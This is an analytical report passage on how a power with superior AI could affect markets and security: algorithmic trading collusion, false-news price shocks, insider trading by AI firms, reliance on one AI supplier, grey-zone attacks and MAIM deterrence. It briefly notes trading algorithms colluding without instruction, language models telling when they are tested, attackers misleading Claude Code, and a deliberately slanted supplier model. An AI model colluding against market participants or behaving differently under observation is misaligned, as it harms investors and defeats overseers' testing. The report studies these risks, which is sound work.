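Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair complaint, especially about collusion by bad luck. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not count it as collusion, because it comes from a learning error. But the investors on the other side lose money whatever it is called. The objection matters more for punishment, since it would be odd to fine a firm for a learning error in its program.

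The algorithms were also very simple, and real trading firms use better ones. Better learning might well remove collusion by bad luck, which depends on a mistake. It would not necessarily remove collusion by threat. Dou and colleagues proved that even fully rational traders can sustain that kind under the right conditions, and the experiments with planning algorithms also suggest it could persist.

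The time needed for learning is a more serious practical obstacle. Suppose an algorithm's table has 1,000 situations and 15 possible orders, and it needs to try each combination 1,000 times. Those 15 million rounds of trading would take about two and a half years at one round per second during American trading hours, and many of the early orders would be random and lose money. The market would also change in the meantime. A firm would avoid most of the delay and losses by training the algorithm in a simulation, but the algorithm would then have learned to cooperate with simulated rivals, which might behave nothing like the real ones.

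The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. Every informed trader knows the asset's exact value, and the number of informed traders is fixed, so no newcomer can undercut them. Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms are more credible than experiments with people in one respect, because an algorithm does not know whether it is in a laboratory. This is true of Q-learning algorithms, so they do not behave differently because someone is watching, but their behavior in a simulated market may still not carry over to a real one.

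Neither set of experiments used language models, which may behave differently. A language model can read the rules and might refuse to break them, and it can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Several language models trading in the same market could also write to each other, which would make collusion easier but leave the kind of evidence that regulators already know how to use.

There is little evidence on whether trading algorithms collude in real markets. Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input. The commission has also approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning, so learning algorithms are already used in real markets.

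### When one trader has a better algorithm

The experiments used identical algorithms with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but is not essential. Real traders might have similar algorithms if they bought them from the same supplier or built them on the same underlying model. The supplier would then link competitors who had never dealt with each other, much as a shared wholesaler can help shops keep prices high.

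Dou and colleagues also considered what would happen if one trader adopted a superior algorithm. It could make the others' strategies unprofitable, so they would upgrade too, until hardly anyone made a profit. The researchers think traders would therefore avoid starting this race and settle on similarly basic algorithms.

This argument fails if the others cannot upgrade, because a trader with exclusive control of the best AI would then have no reason to hold back. In the Kyle example, ten traders who collude perfectly make $10,000 each, while a trader who alone has the information makes $100,000. A single power would therefore gain more by trading alone, and collusion between algorithms is mainly a danger in markets where several firms have similar AI.

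A company that was the only supplier of the best trading AI could also profit by selling it to competing funds. Funds trading separately would compete away part of their gains. But if the supplier's AI learned to trade cautiously on behalf of all of them, they could earn nearly as much as a monopolist without exchanging any messages for regulators to find, and the supplier could charge them for it.

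## What a single power could and could not do to a market

Someone might attack a market to make money, to gain control of companies or to damage a rival's economy. A trader who wants a profit needs the price to move, and has to close the position before the price moves back. An investor who wants control of a company needs its shares to stay cheap for the weeks or months it takes to buy a large stake. An attacker who only wants to do damage doesn't need to sell at a good price, or at all.

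### What better AI adds to a trader's profits

The owner of the best AI could make money honestly by forecasting better than other investors, or by understanding a long court judgment before they finished reading it. Trading firms already compete in these ways. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-speed and algorithmic trading firms relate to AI.

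An owner that developed the AI itself would also know what its next model could do, and when it would come out, before investors in the businesses it threatened did. If the owner was willing to manipulate the market, it could coordinate its trades with a campaign of fake praise and sell as soon as the price responded. Manipulators have long done this by hand, so AI would mainly improve the timing and add more voices.

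A trader with better AI still needs other people to trade with. In Kyle's model, if uninformed trading halves, a lone informed trader's profit also halves, however good the forecast. AI also can't reliably predict decisions that nobody has made yet, and some information never reaches a computer. Goldstein expects human traders to stay in the market because they will keep sources of information that algorithms lack.

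### How long false news moves a price

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points, or 0.98 per cent, and the S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Newsday. Newsday reports that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds, but other accounts say it took three or four minutes. Both indexes ended the day higher. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so anyone with access to the wire had a reason to doubt it.

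AI probably played a part in a similar scare on 22 May 2023, when a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls this possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market. Local authorities debunked the picture within 20 minutes, according to Kertscher, and the index recovered as the news got out. Snopes says only that the photograph may have caused the dip, which is reasonable because the index often moves by 0.3 per cent for no obvious reason.

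The false report that moved prices most involved no forgery. On 7 April 2025, with share prices falling because of President Trump's tariffs, an interviewer asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a possible 90-day pause. Hassett gave a noncommittal answer, which accounts on X greatly exaggerated (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*). An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. CNBC commentators then discussed it on air, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC (Michigan Public, 2025).

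The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7 per cent that morning, then jumped to 3.4 per cent up. It gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10.08 and 10.18 and lost all of it by 10.41, after the White House denied the report, according to Mint. It closed 0.2 per cent down.

The size of the three price moves had little to do with how good the deception was. A misreported interview moved the market far more than a fake photograph because the news was plausible and investors badly wanted it to be true. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China. So AI might help a manipulator more by predicting which false claims investors are ready to believe than by making better forgeries.

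Each price recovered once someone with authority denied the claim. A rumour that a small company had falsified its accounts might last much longer, because outsiders can't check the books and would give little weight to the company's denial.

A manipulator can make only a limited profit from even a huge market move. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes a swing of 8 per cent in about 30 minutes. A trader who caught all of it would have made roughly $8 million on a $100 million position. To make $1 billion, the trader would have needed to buy a $12.5 billion position without pushing the price up, then sell it within minutes to people who still believed the story.

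An honest trader could also have profited by using better AI to compare the headline with Hassett's actual words and start selling within seconds, which would have brought the price back sooner. If only one trader had such a system, they would have collected most of the profit from other people's mistake, but if many had it, the jump would probably have been much smaller.

### The scenario of taking over a country through its boardrooms

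Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2025), in *Advances in Agentic AI*, describe how one country might take over another "without firing a single shot". In their scenario, a hostile state combines hacking, trading and social media to manipulate the share price of a listed company. The state puts its profits into larger operations. It also builds a large enough stake to get a seat on the company's board, and uses the seat to steer the company in its own interest. They proposed the scenario after the Spanish armed forces asked them to consider writing a paper for NATO about advances in AI. NATO did not accept the paper.

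Nobody has documented such an attack. The scenario comes from a team that says its own technology could coordinate one. As a defence, the team proposes software that coordinates a company's departments, such as communications and finance, and it sells software of this kind. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot directly validate its technology because it is proprietary. The team names no target in the scenario and gives no figures for the stake or the cost.

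The manipulation is plausible, because false news does move share prices. Turning a brief fall into a large stake is much harder. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and investors trade $50 million of its shares on a normal day, or about $4 million in half an hour. An attacker who used a false report to push the price down for half an hour, and bought every share that anyone sold, would acquire about 0.04 per cent of the company. Even if the scare made trading ten times as heavy, the attacker would acquire only 0.4 per cent.

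A 5 per cent stake would cost about $500 million, and an attacker that accounted for a fifth of normal trading would need 50 trading days to buy it. A brief scare would therefore be almost useless. The attacker would have to keep the price down for ten weeks while the company published its results and answered the rumours.

Reinvesting the profits would not solve this problem. Each operation would have to be larger than the last, but the amount of uninformed trading in these markets does not grow to match. Each operation would also give investigators another set of trades to compare.

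The attacker would then have to reveal itself. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it, and the government can review foreign investments in sensitive industries that come with a board seat. The attacker could divide the stake among front companies, and AI might help to run them convincingly, but they would have to vote together to get a director elected, which would be a clue that they had the same owner.

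One director seldom controls a company. Other directors can outvote a newcomer who proposes something against the company's interest, and shareholders can sue. A board seat may be more useful for spying, because directors see confidential plans.

A state with $500 million to spend could also just buy the shares openly. If manipulation made them 10 per cent cheaper, it would save $50 million but risk exposing the operation. Exclusive access to advanced AI would help more with other parts of a takeover, such as finding companies with weak boards or influencing how other shareholders vote. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to how a state would gain control of large companies, though it is more credible for small ones with few shareholders and little press coverage.

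### When an AI company's own announcements move prices

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviewed contracts and tracked compliance with the law. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and software, then lost about 15 per cent of its market value, while its competitors RELX and Wolters Kluwer lost 14 and 13 per cent. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* notes that the division serving lawyers brought in roughly half of Thomson Reuters' revenue. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* describes how the fear spread to other software companies, whose products investors thought AI might make obsolete.

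Shares in RELX and Wolters Kluwer did not start falling until the Tuesday. Anyone who understood over the weekend what the plugins meant could have bet against these companies on the Monday, using only public information.

An essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a similar effect in September. It argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. On 14 September, shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by more than 10 per cent in Asian trading, and chipmakers' shares fell in Asia and the United States. Shares in software companies such as Adobe and Workday rose, since slower progress might give them more time, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*. The article does not allege that anyone traded on the essay in advance, but a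 person who had read a draft would have known something valuable about a dozen companies without having inside information from any of them.

Suppose an AI company bets against a legal publisher the day before launching a competing product. The product is real and the announcement is true, so the company has sent no false signal and has probably not manipulated the market. Whether it has committed insider trading depends on the country. In American law, insider trading usually requires a breach of duty. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) explains that insiders owe a duty to their own shareholders, and that the law also prohibits trading on information obtained in confidence. A company that uses its own plans to trade another company's shares does not obviously break either rule. The European Union's market abuse regulation does not require a breach of duty, so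 the same bet might be illegal there.

An employee who made the bet for personal gain would be in a much weaker legal position. In the leading American case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Matthew Panuwat of using confidential news that Pfizer was about to buy his employer, Medivation, to trade options on a competitor, Incyte. According to Best Lawyers, he bought the options seven minutes after hearing from his chief executive about Pfizer's interest. Courts upheld the SEC's theory, but Goodwin's *Year Two of Filing Insider Trading Policies* (2026) reports only one further case that seems to rely on it, which ended in a settlement.

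An AI supplier may also hold its customers' secrets. If banks and law firms use its model to draft merger agreements, the supplier could learn of takeovers before the market does. Trading on that knowledge would breach the customers' confidence. Skadden warns that a firm that lets an AI model trade may be at risk if its staff know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the model can use such information improperly. A sole supplier of the best AI would have unusually broad access to such information, because competing firms on both sides of a deal would be its customers.

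The company is clearly manipulating the market if it says something false to move a price, for example by exaggerating what its product can do. A sincere statement timed to suit a trade is harder to judge. European law covers a commentator who buys a share, praises it and hides the purchase. An executive who bet against SoftBank and then published a sincere essay about AI safety would be doing something similar, but the essay might not mention SoftBank, and a regulator would struggle to show that it was an opinion about SoftBank's shares.

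A monopoly would make this worse. Investors can test a released product, as they could with the legal plugins, but nobody outside a company can test its claims about an unreleased model. If the company were far ahead, even its competitors could not judge whether the claims were plausible. A false announcement about such a model could move prices for months, because no authority could debunk it in 20 minutes.

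Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026) reports that Amodei sold about 3.37 million shares for $280 million, or roughly the $83 offering price per share, and disclosed the sale. He still holds or controls almost 239 million. At $82 a share, a 5 per cent change in the price changes the value of those shares by nearly $1 billion. For an executive with a stake that large, the ordinary effect of public statements on the company's own share price matters much more than any profit from secretly betting against other companies.

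Before its listing, Anthropic considered requiring all employees to sell their shares through plans that fix the timing in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that such plans would not stop an employee from betting on the date of a model release in a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of events. In December 2025, four accounts on the prediction market Polymarket made more than $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information writes that the payout added to suspicions of inside knowledge, but the traders may have guessed well.

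### What holds an attacker back

Publishing a false headline costs almost nothing, but moving a price by trading takes money and usually loses some of it. Jane Street's alleged strategy in India could absorb such losses only because the linked options market was much larger, and few markets have that imbalance. Distorting the S&P 500 in the same way would take far more capital, and the attacker's own purchases would raise the price of each further share.

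Exchanges can also stop trading. In the United States, all share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A 15-minute halt would give officials time to deny most false stories, though an attacker who wanted disruption might regard the halt as a success. But none of the three hoaxes and errors described above came close to triggering a halt, and because halts apply only to falls, they would not have stopped the jump in April 2025.

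Investigators can work out afterwards who traded. The SEC looked into the false Associated Press message within days, and anyone who had bet on a fall minutes earlier would have been an obvious suspect. Opening a brokerage account normally requires proof of identity, unlike opening an account on X, so a thousand fake traders are much harder to conceal than a thousand fake commentators. Detection threatens a foreign state less than a company, because a regulator cannot easily prosecute a state, though the regulator's government may be able to freeze the state's assets.

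The attacker may also damage its own investments. If a state held $500 billion of a rival's bonds and pushed their price down by 5 per cent, it would lose $25 billion on paper. The damage might also spread. On 14 September the selling began in Asia and reached Europe and the United States the same day. A country that sanctions have largely cut off from foreign markets has much less to lose, but it is also unlikely to have the best AI to itself. The United States and China, the most likely candidates, both have a lot to lose from a financial crisis in the other.

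### An attacker who accepts losses

Most of these limits apply to someone who wants a profit. A state at war might consider a loss of several billion dollars small compared with the cost of its missiles. Price impact would then help the attacker, because each sale would do more damage the further it pushed the price down. The attacker would not have to find a buyer at a good price or get out in time.

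Such an attack would still have to do damage that lasted after the price recovered, which could happen, for example, if investors had borrowed to buy shares. Suppose a fund invests $10 million of its own money and $40 million of borrowed money. If its shares fall by 10 per cent, it loses $5 million, which is half its own money. To restore its original ratio of debt to its own money, it has to sell $20 million of shares, which pushes prices down further and may force other funds to sell. If the price then recovers, the fund gains nothing on the shares it sold.

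Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and he warned of this kind of fragility in an August letter (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He wrote that increased borrowing in bond and share markets was interacting with high valuations and optimism about AI, and that this could amplify a future correction. Such a correction could happen without an attack, but a market in this condition would be easier to damage.

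A false report that a healthy bank is about to fail can cause it to fail if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. This is probably the most serious way to damage an economy with disinformation, since a correction might come too late. Central banks can limit the danger by lending to sound banks until the panic passes.

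A single power with strong cyber capabilities could also try to delay the correction. Prices recovered in 2013 partly because the Associated Press could deny the false message from another account. If an attacker disabled a bank's website and telephone lines before spreading a rumour about it, customers could not check the rumour with the bank. Combining the cyberattack with the rumour would be harder than doing either alone, and broadcasters and the central bank could still issue a denial.

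### Many firms relying on one AI supplier

Banks and investment funds that use the same AI could disrupt a market without anyone intending it. Suppose 100 funds read the same announcement, and each either buys or sells $10 million of a company's shares. If they decide independently and are equally likely to buy or sell, most of the orders cancel out, and total purchases and total sales typically differ by about $100 million. If they all follow the same model and it classifies the news as bad, they sell $1 billion. In practice funds would give the model different data and instructions, so the effect would be smaller.

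The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, and that a flaw in a widely used model could cause many lenders to misjudge the same risks. About half the firms in its 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. At the time, AI that traded by itself did not seem to be widely used. The Bank also noted that freely available models could keep the AI market from becoming too concentrated.

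A state or company that controlled the dominant supplier could do the same thing on purpose. It could train the model to judge a particular country's banks too harshly, so that hundreds of lenders withdrew credit while each believed it had reached its own conclusion. This would need little capital and no false news, and it would involve no suspicious trades by the attacker. But it would work only if customers relied heavily on the model's judgement, and lenders that compared its ratings with published accounts or with another model might notice the slant. Success would also depend more on the supplier's market share than on having the best AI.

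The owner could also switch the service off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 to comply with the US government's order. A bank that could not make loans or detect fraud without those models would have been in serious trouble. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* describes a report by Canadian regulators that uses a global IT outage in July 2024 to illustrate reliance on a few suppliers. The accidental outage caused about $5.4 billion in financial losses. A deliberate shutdown might cost more, but everybody would know who had done it, and customers would have good reason to switch suppliers, even to one with a worse model.

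Regulators know little about how similar firms' AI systems have become. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that authorities were still at an "early stage" of monitoring AI in finance when the Financial Stability Board examined their work in October 2025. They found market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers especially hard to track because data was limited.

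Their response has since become more active. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out whether AI systems might "herd", or all sell together, during a crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 30 June, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, discussed how AI agents are changing markets and payments in the speech *Agents of change* (2026). The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports Breeden's concern that agents might all respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment. Breeden also said it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, according to Euronext.

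The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if AI models malfunctioned. It is also considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, which would help after a cyber attack or the loss of a supplier. A kill switch would be harder to use well, because regulators would have to decide within minutes whether the models were malfunctioning or had correctly recognised bad news. If they stopped trading by mistake, investors who had good reason to sell would be unable to.

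## How the targets of a single power respond

How much a single power gains from an attack depends partly on how its targets respond. If they don't discover the attack, or discover it and do nothing, the power can keep attacking for as long as its lead in AI lasts. If they retaliate with something other than AI, it may lose more than it gained.

### Two kinds of asymmetry

People use "asymmetric" for two nearly opposite situations. In one, AI is so cheap that a weak actor can hurt a strong one, which narrows the gap between them. In the other, one actor has AI that nobody else can match, which widens the gap and leaves its targets unable to answer in kind.

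In the documented cases, the Iranians who invented seven journalists, the Chinese group that misled Claude Code and the criminals with stolen access keys all used cheap AI products that their victims could also buy. Attackers don't need the best model either. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, finds that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, although they trail American ones (CNAS, 2026).

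The closest known case to exclusive AI is the few weeks when only Anthropic had Mythos Preview, and the company used that time to get software repaired. There is no public evidence that anyone has attacked a victim with AI that the victim could not have obtained.

A target that cannot respond in kind can usually respond in another way. Iran's experience with Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is probably the best precedent. Around 2010 the worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Iran had no comparable weapon and did not respond with open force. Over the next few years, according to American prosecutors, hackers working for Iran flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. If this was retaliation, the conflict spread to new targets without becoming a war.

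### Why these attacks suit the grey zone

Grey-zone actions stay below the level that would normally bring a military response. Cyber attacks, influence operations and market manipulation work well as grey-zone actions partly because victims struggle to prove who was responsible.

Harding and Dickson, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, tested how much this matters in three wargames for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank. Experts from government, industry and universities played cabinet members after a deadly cyber attack on the United States. In the Russian scenario, an attack cut off heating for millions in winter. One security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the intelligence agencies had not decided who was responsible. Some players wanted to accuse Russia at once, while others thought allies would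 not support retaliation without proof. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against".

Doubt about who is behind an attack can also change what kind of response people want. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which nobody knew who was behind a massive cyber attack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. The last possibility gives a guilty government a new excuse, because it could claim that its AI had acted without orders, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove.

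A monopoly may make denial harder, though. If only one state has a model capable of a particular break-in, the break-in is evidence against that state. The holder could avoid this by using methods that others also have, but it would give up much of its advantage. It could also keep the model secret so that nobody knows whom to suspect. A victim with weaker AI might not be able to tell that no one else could have carried out the attack.

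The harm is also often reversible. Share prices recovered within minutes of the hoaxes described earlier, websites come back online, and governments can deny a forged letter. A victim may reasonably decide that retaliating would hurt it more than the original attack did. The theft of secrets can't be undone, but the victim still has its own copy and may not feel the loss for years.

### What international law forbids

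The attacker's third advantage is that the legal thresholds are unclear. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Under this ruling, a state can suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to reply with force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

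The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre, applies these rules to computers by comparing an operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack. Hacking a dam to open its floodgates would be a use of force, but copying files would not. The experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that crashed a major stock exchange would be an armed attack. Some thought financial loss alone could not make it one, while others thought the consequences might be catastrophic enough. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough.

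A separate rule, non-intervention, forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Changing vote totals would break this rule, but ordinary propaganda would not. Covert influence falls somewhere between them. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn project, has argued that hiding who is speaking can deprive voters of a free choice and so amount to coercion. Jens David Ohlin, another legal scholar, thinks coercion describes covert influence poorly and relies instead on a people's right to self-determination. Because Schmitt's argument depends largely on the disguise, a chatbot that argued openly for a foreign government would probably break no rule on his view.

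Legal limits on economic pressure are even weaker. The UN Charter's drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice did not regard American cuts in aid, sugar imports and trade as unlawful intervention under customary law. A 2023 European Union law allows trade countermeasures against foreign states that use trade or investment to force a policy choice. A secret attack on a country's currency might do more harm than a tariff, but it is hard to call coercion because it comes with no demand.

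A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures. These are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's servers, and they must be proportionate and stop short of force. A state that takes them against the wrong government breaks the law itself. Countries without advanced AI might want a stronger ally to take countermeasures for them, but lawyers dispute whether this is legal. In 2019, Estonia argued that allies could do so, while France argued that they could not.

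If the single power is a company, victims could generally hold its home state responsible only by showing that the state had directed or controlled the operation.

### From a covert act to armed force

Suppose a state that alone has advanced AI breaks into a rival's finance ministry, copies its private messages and publishes the most embarrassing ones on a fake news site, along with two forgeries. The attacker could stop there and lose almost nothing, since nobody has accused it of anything. But if the leak brings down the finance minister and nobody responds, the attacker will probably try again, and soon, because rivals may match its AI within months.

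Once the ministry suspects another government, it can repair its systems, warn officials and complain in private, which lets both governments drop the matter without losing face. Journalists or security firms might remove that option by naming a culprit first. The ministry may also be too afraid to drop the matter if it can't work out how the intruder got in, because it may assume that the intruder is still there and has reached other ministries.

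Voters will ask how the government plans to respond once it publicly names the attacker. But the accusation can also end the matter. It exposes the attacker's methods and warns other targets, which may be enough punishment for a leak. The attacker can deny everything, which gives both sides an excuse to stop.

If the attacks continue, the obvious next step is sanctions or a counter-operation, but neither appealed much to the players in the games that Harding and Dickson describe. Russia and Iran were already under heavy sanctions, and sanctions on China would have hurt Americans as well. Cyber experts among the players warned that a cyber response against Russia would probably take weeks to prepare, and other players doubted that the public would be satisfied with a response it could not see. A victim whose banks and offices relied on the attacker's AI would be even less free to impose sanctions.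 A limited, visible response gives both sides the best chance to stop, provided they agree on what is proportionate. The attacker may mistake a response meant to be restrained for weakness or for the start of a war.

A victim that expects the attacks to last as long as its rival has the better AI may decide to attack the rival's AI project. It could start by interfering with the project's computers and later hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables. These data centres may also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so the rival could mistake the sabotage for preparation for war. The rival could still defuse the crisis by accepting inspections or sharing access to its model, although it would have to admit that it has the model.

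A target is probably most likely to respond with armed force when an attack kills people. In the scenario where Iran breached the Hoover Dam, killing thousands, and intelligence agencies were confident of its guilt, the players immediately favoured military strikes. They were much more cautious towards Russia and China, where the scenarios involved fewer deaths, less certainty and a stronger opponent. Harding and Dickson acknowledge that the games cannot show which of these factors mattered most, because all three changed together. The players were also Americans with the world's strongest armed forces behind them. A small country in the same position might turn to its allies instead of launching strikes itself.

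Propaganda and price manipulation seldom kill anyone, so they are unlikely to lead to war by themselves. They are more dangerous during a crisis. In the Chinese scenario, hackers poisoned Chicago's water while China was blockading Taiwan, and the players treated the two as parts of one attack. Taiwan appears 50 times in the transcript and Chicago 11 times.

Repeated operations also raise the risk of war. Five transitions separate the covert act from armed force. If each had a one in five chance of happening, a single act would lead to war about once in 3,000 times, and a thousand independent acts would carry a 27 per cent chance of at least one war. The one in five is invented, and real acts are not independent, since governments can get used to provocations or lose patience with them. But a state whose AI lets it run a thousand operations instead of ten takes a much larger risk, even if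 each operation looks safe.

This makes two premises of the claim about a single power hard to reconcile. The third requires that the holder can get away with using its AI, and the fourth requires that the targets respond. Both can hold if early successes encourage the holder to go too far. Otherwise, acts small enough to go unanswered will often gain too little to change the balance of power.

### Influence operations in the 2026 Iran war

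American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, dozens of social media accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had switched to propaganda about the war, according to a Clemson University study reported by the Bulgarian newspaper Sega. Some of the same stories had appeared in earlier Iranian operations that exploited divisions in the West, such as disputes over American immigration policy.

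The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* describes fake videos of missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln and an altered satellite image of an American radar base that appeared in the Tehran Times. Cyabra, a company that analyses social media, counted more than 145 million views of Iranian-linked disinformation in under two weeks. It found tens of thousands of fake accounts posting identical material at the same times.

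As with the face-swapped videos, view counts are a poor guide to how many people believed the material. It is also unclear how much of the false content came from Iran. Experts told PolitiFact, in *How Iran conducts influence operations*, that many of the accounts spreading misinformation had not been linked to the Iranian government. The American government used AI openly. Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) reports that the White House posted AI-generated videos about the war, some combining footage of air strikes with popular video effects. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the article also cites American criticism of the videos.

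Iran's campaign shows the weaker side using cheap AI. The BBC's fact-checkers found that someone had altered the satellite image with Google's AI tools, which anyone can use. Darren Linvill, who worked on the Clemson study, thought Iran wanted to weaken support for the war in the United States and Israel, which might shorten it. Polling in mid-March found 58 per cent of Americans against the strikes, but they had many reasons unrelated to the campaign. When the two governments reportedly agreed in mid-June to stop fighting, the terms included reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. Iran's ability to disrupt the strait probably gave it much more bargaining power than the videos did.

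The war is therefore poor evidence that influence operations cause wars, but better evidence that they make wars harder to settle. On the first day, American strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) argues that generative AI lets every side cast doubt on documented events. If any photograph might be fake, a guilty government can deny more, and a mediator has less agreed evidence to work with.

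### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Their idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Either would threaten the rivals' survival.
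2. The rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. They could detect the project and damage it, because it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury.
4. They would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, covertly at first and with physical attacks if necessary.
5. Expecting this, no state would make the bid.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three premises, for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

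| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and the effects of new technology are hard to predict |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up anyway |
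| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat or the sabotage slows AI development. This figure doesn't measure whether the result would be stable. Delaney notes that a war arising from MAIM could become nuclear, so people who agree on all the probabilities might still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM.

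In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would call for an attack. If both sides were looking for such a moment, a misunderstanding could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

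In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered earlier versions of several of these objections. They argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold, since the United States has never specified which cyber attack would bring a nuclear response and nobody has taken down its power grid. They expect the automated AI research that might lead to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to intervene. They also say that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would add warnings, gradual steps and inspections.

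Their last point is the most persuasive, since intelligence agencies don't need a doctrine to plan sabotage. The power grid example is weaker, because rivals may have had no reason to cause a blackout in peacetime. It is also doubtful that states could judge each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proponents admit. Even AISI, which tests models directly, underestimated how well they would do against Zero Energy, and foreign spies would have to guess from electricity use and stolen documents.

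### Why MAIM does not clearly deter small attacks

MAIM is meant to deter a power from building AI dominance. The attacks in this report mostly require a much smaller lead, and they use models that already exist. Destroying a data centre during a training run might stop the next model, but the current one would still run on other computers. A threat to bomb data centres over a leaked email archive or a fake headline would not be credible, because the response would be so much worse than the offence.

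Attribution is also a problem again. Critics had objected that a saboteur might be impossible to identify, which would make retaliation unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM involves no retaliation. A state disrupts a rival's project because the project is dangerous, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. This is a good answer for superintelligence, but it doesn't help a finance ministry that wants to punish whoever stole its messages, because the ministry must first know who did it.

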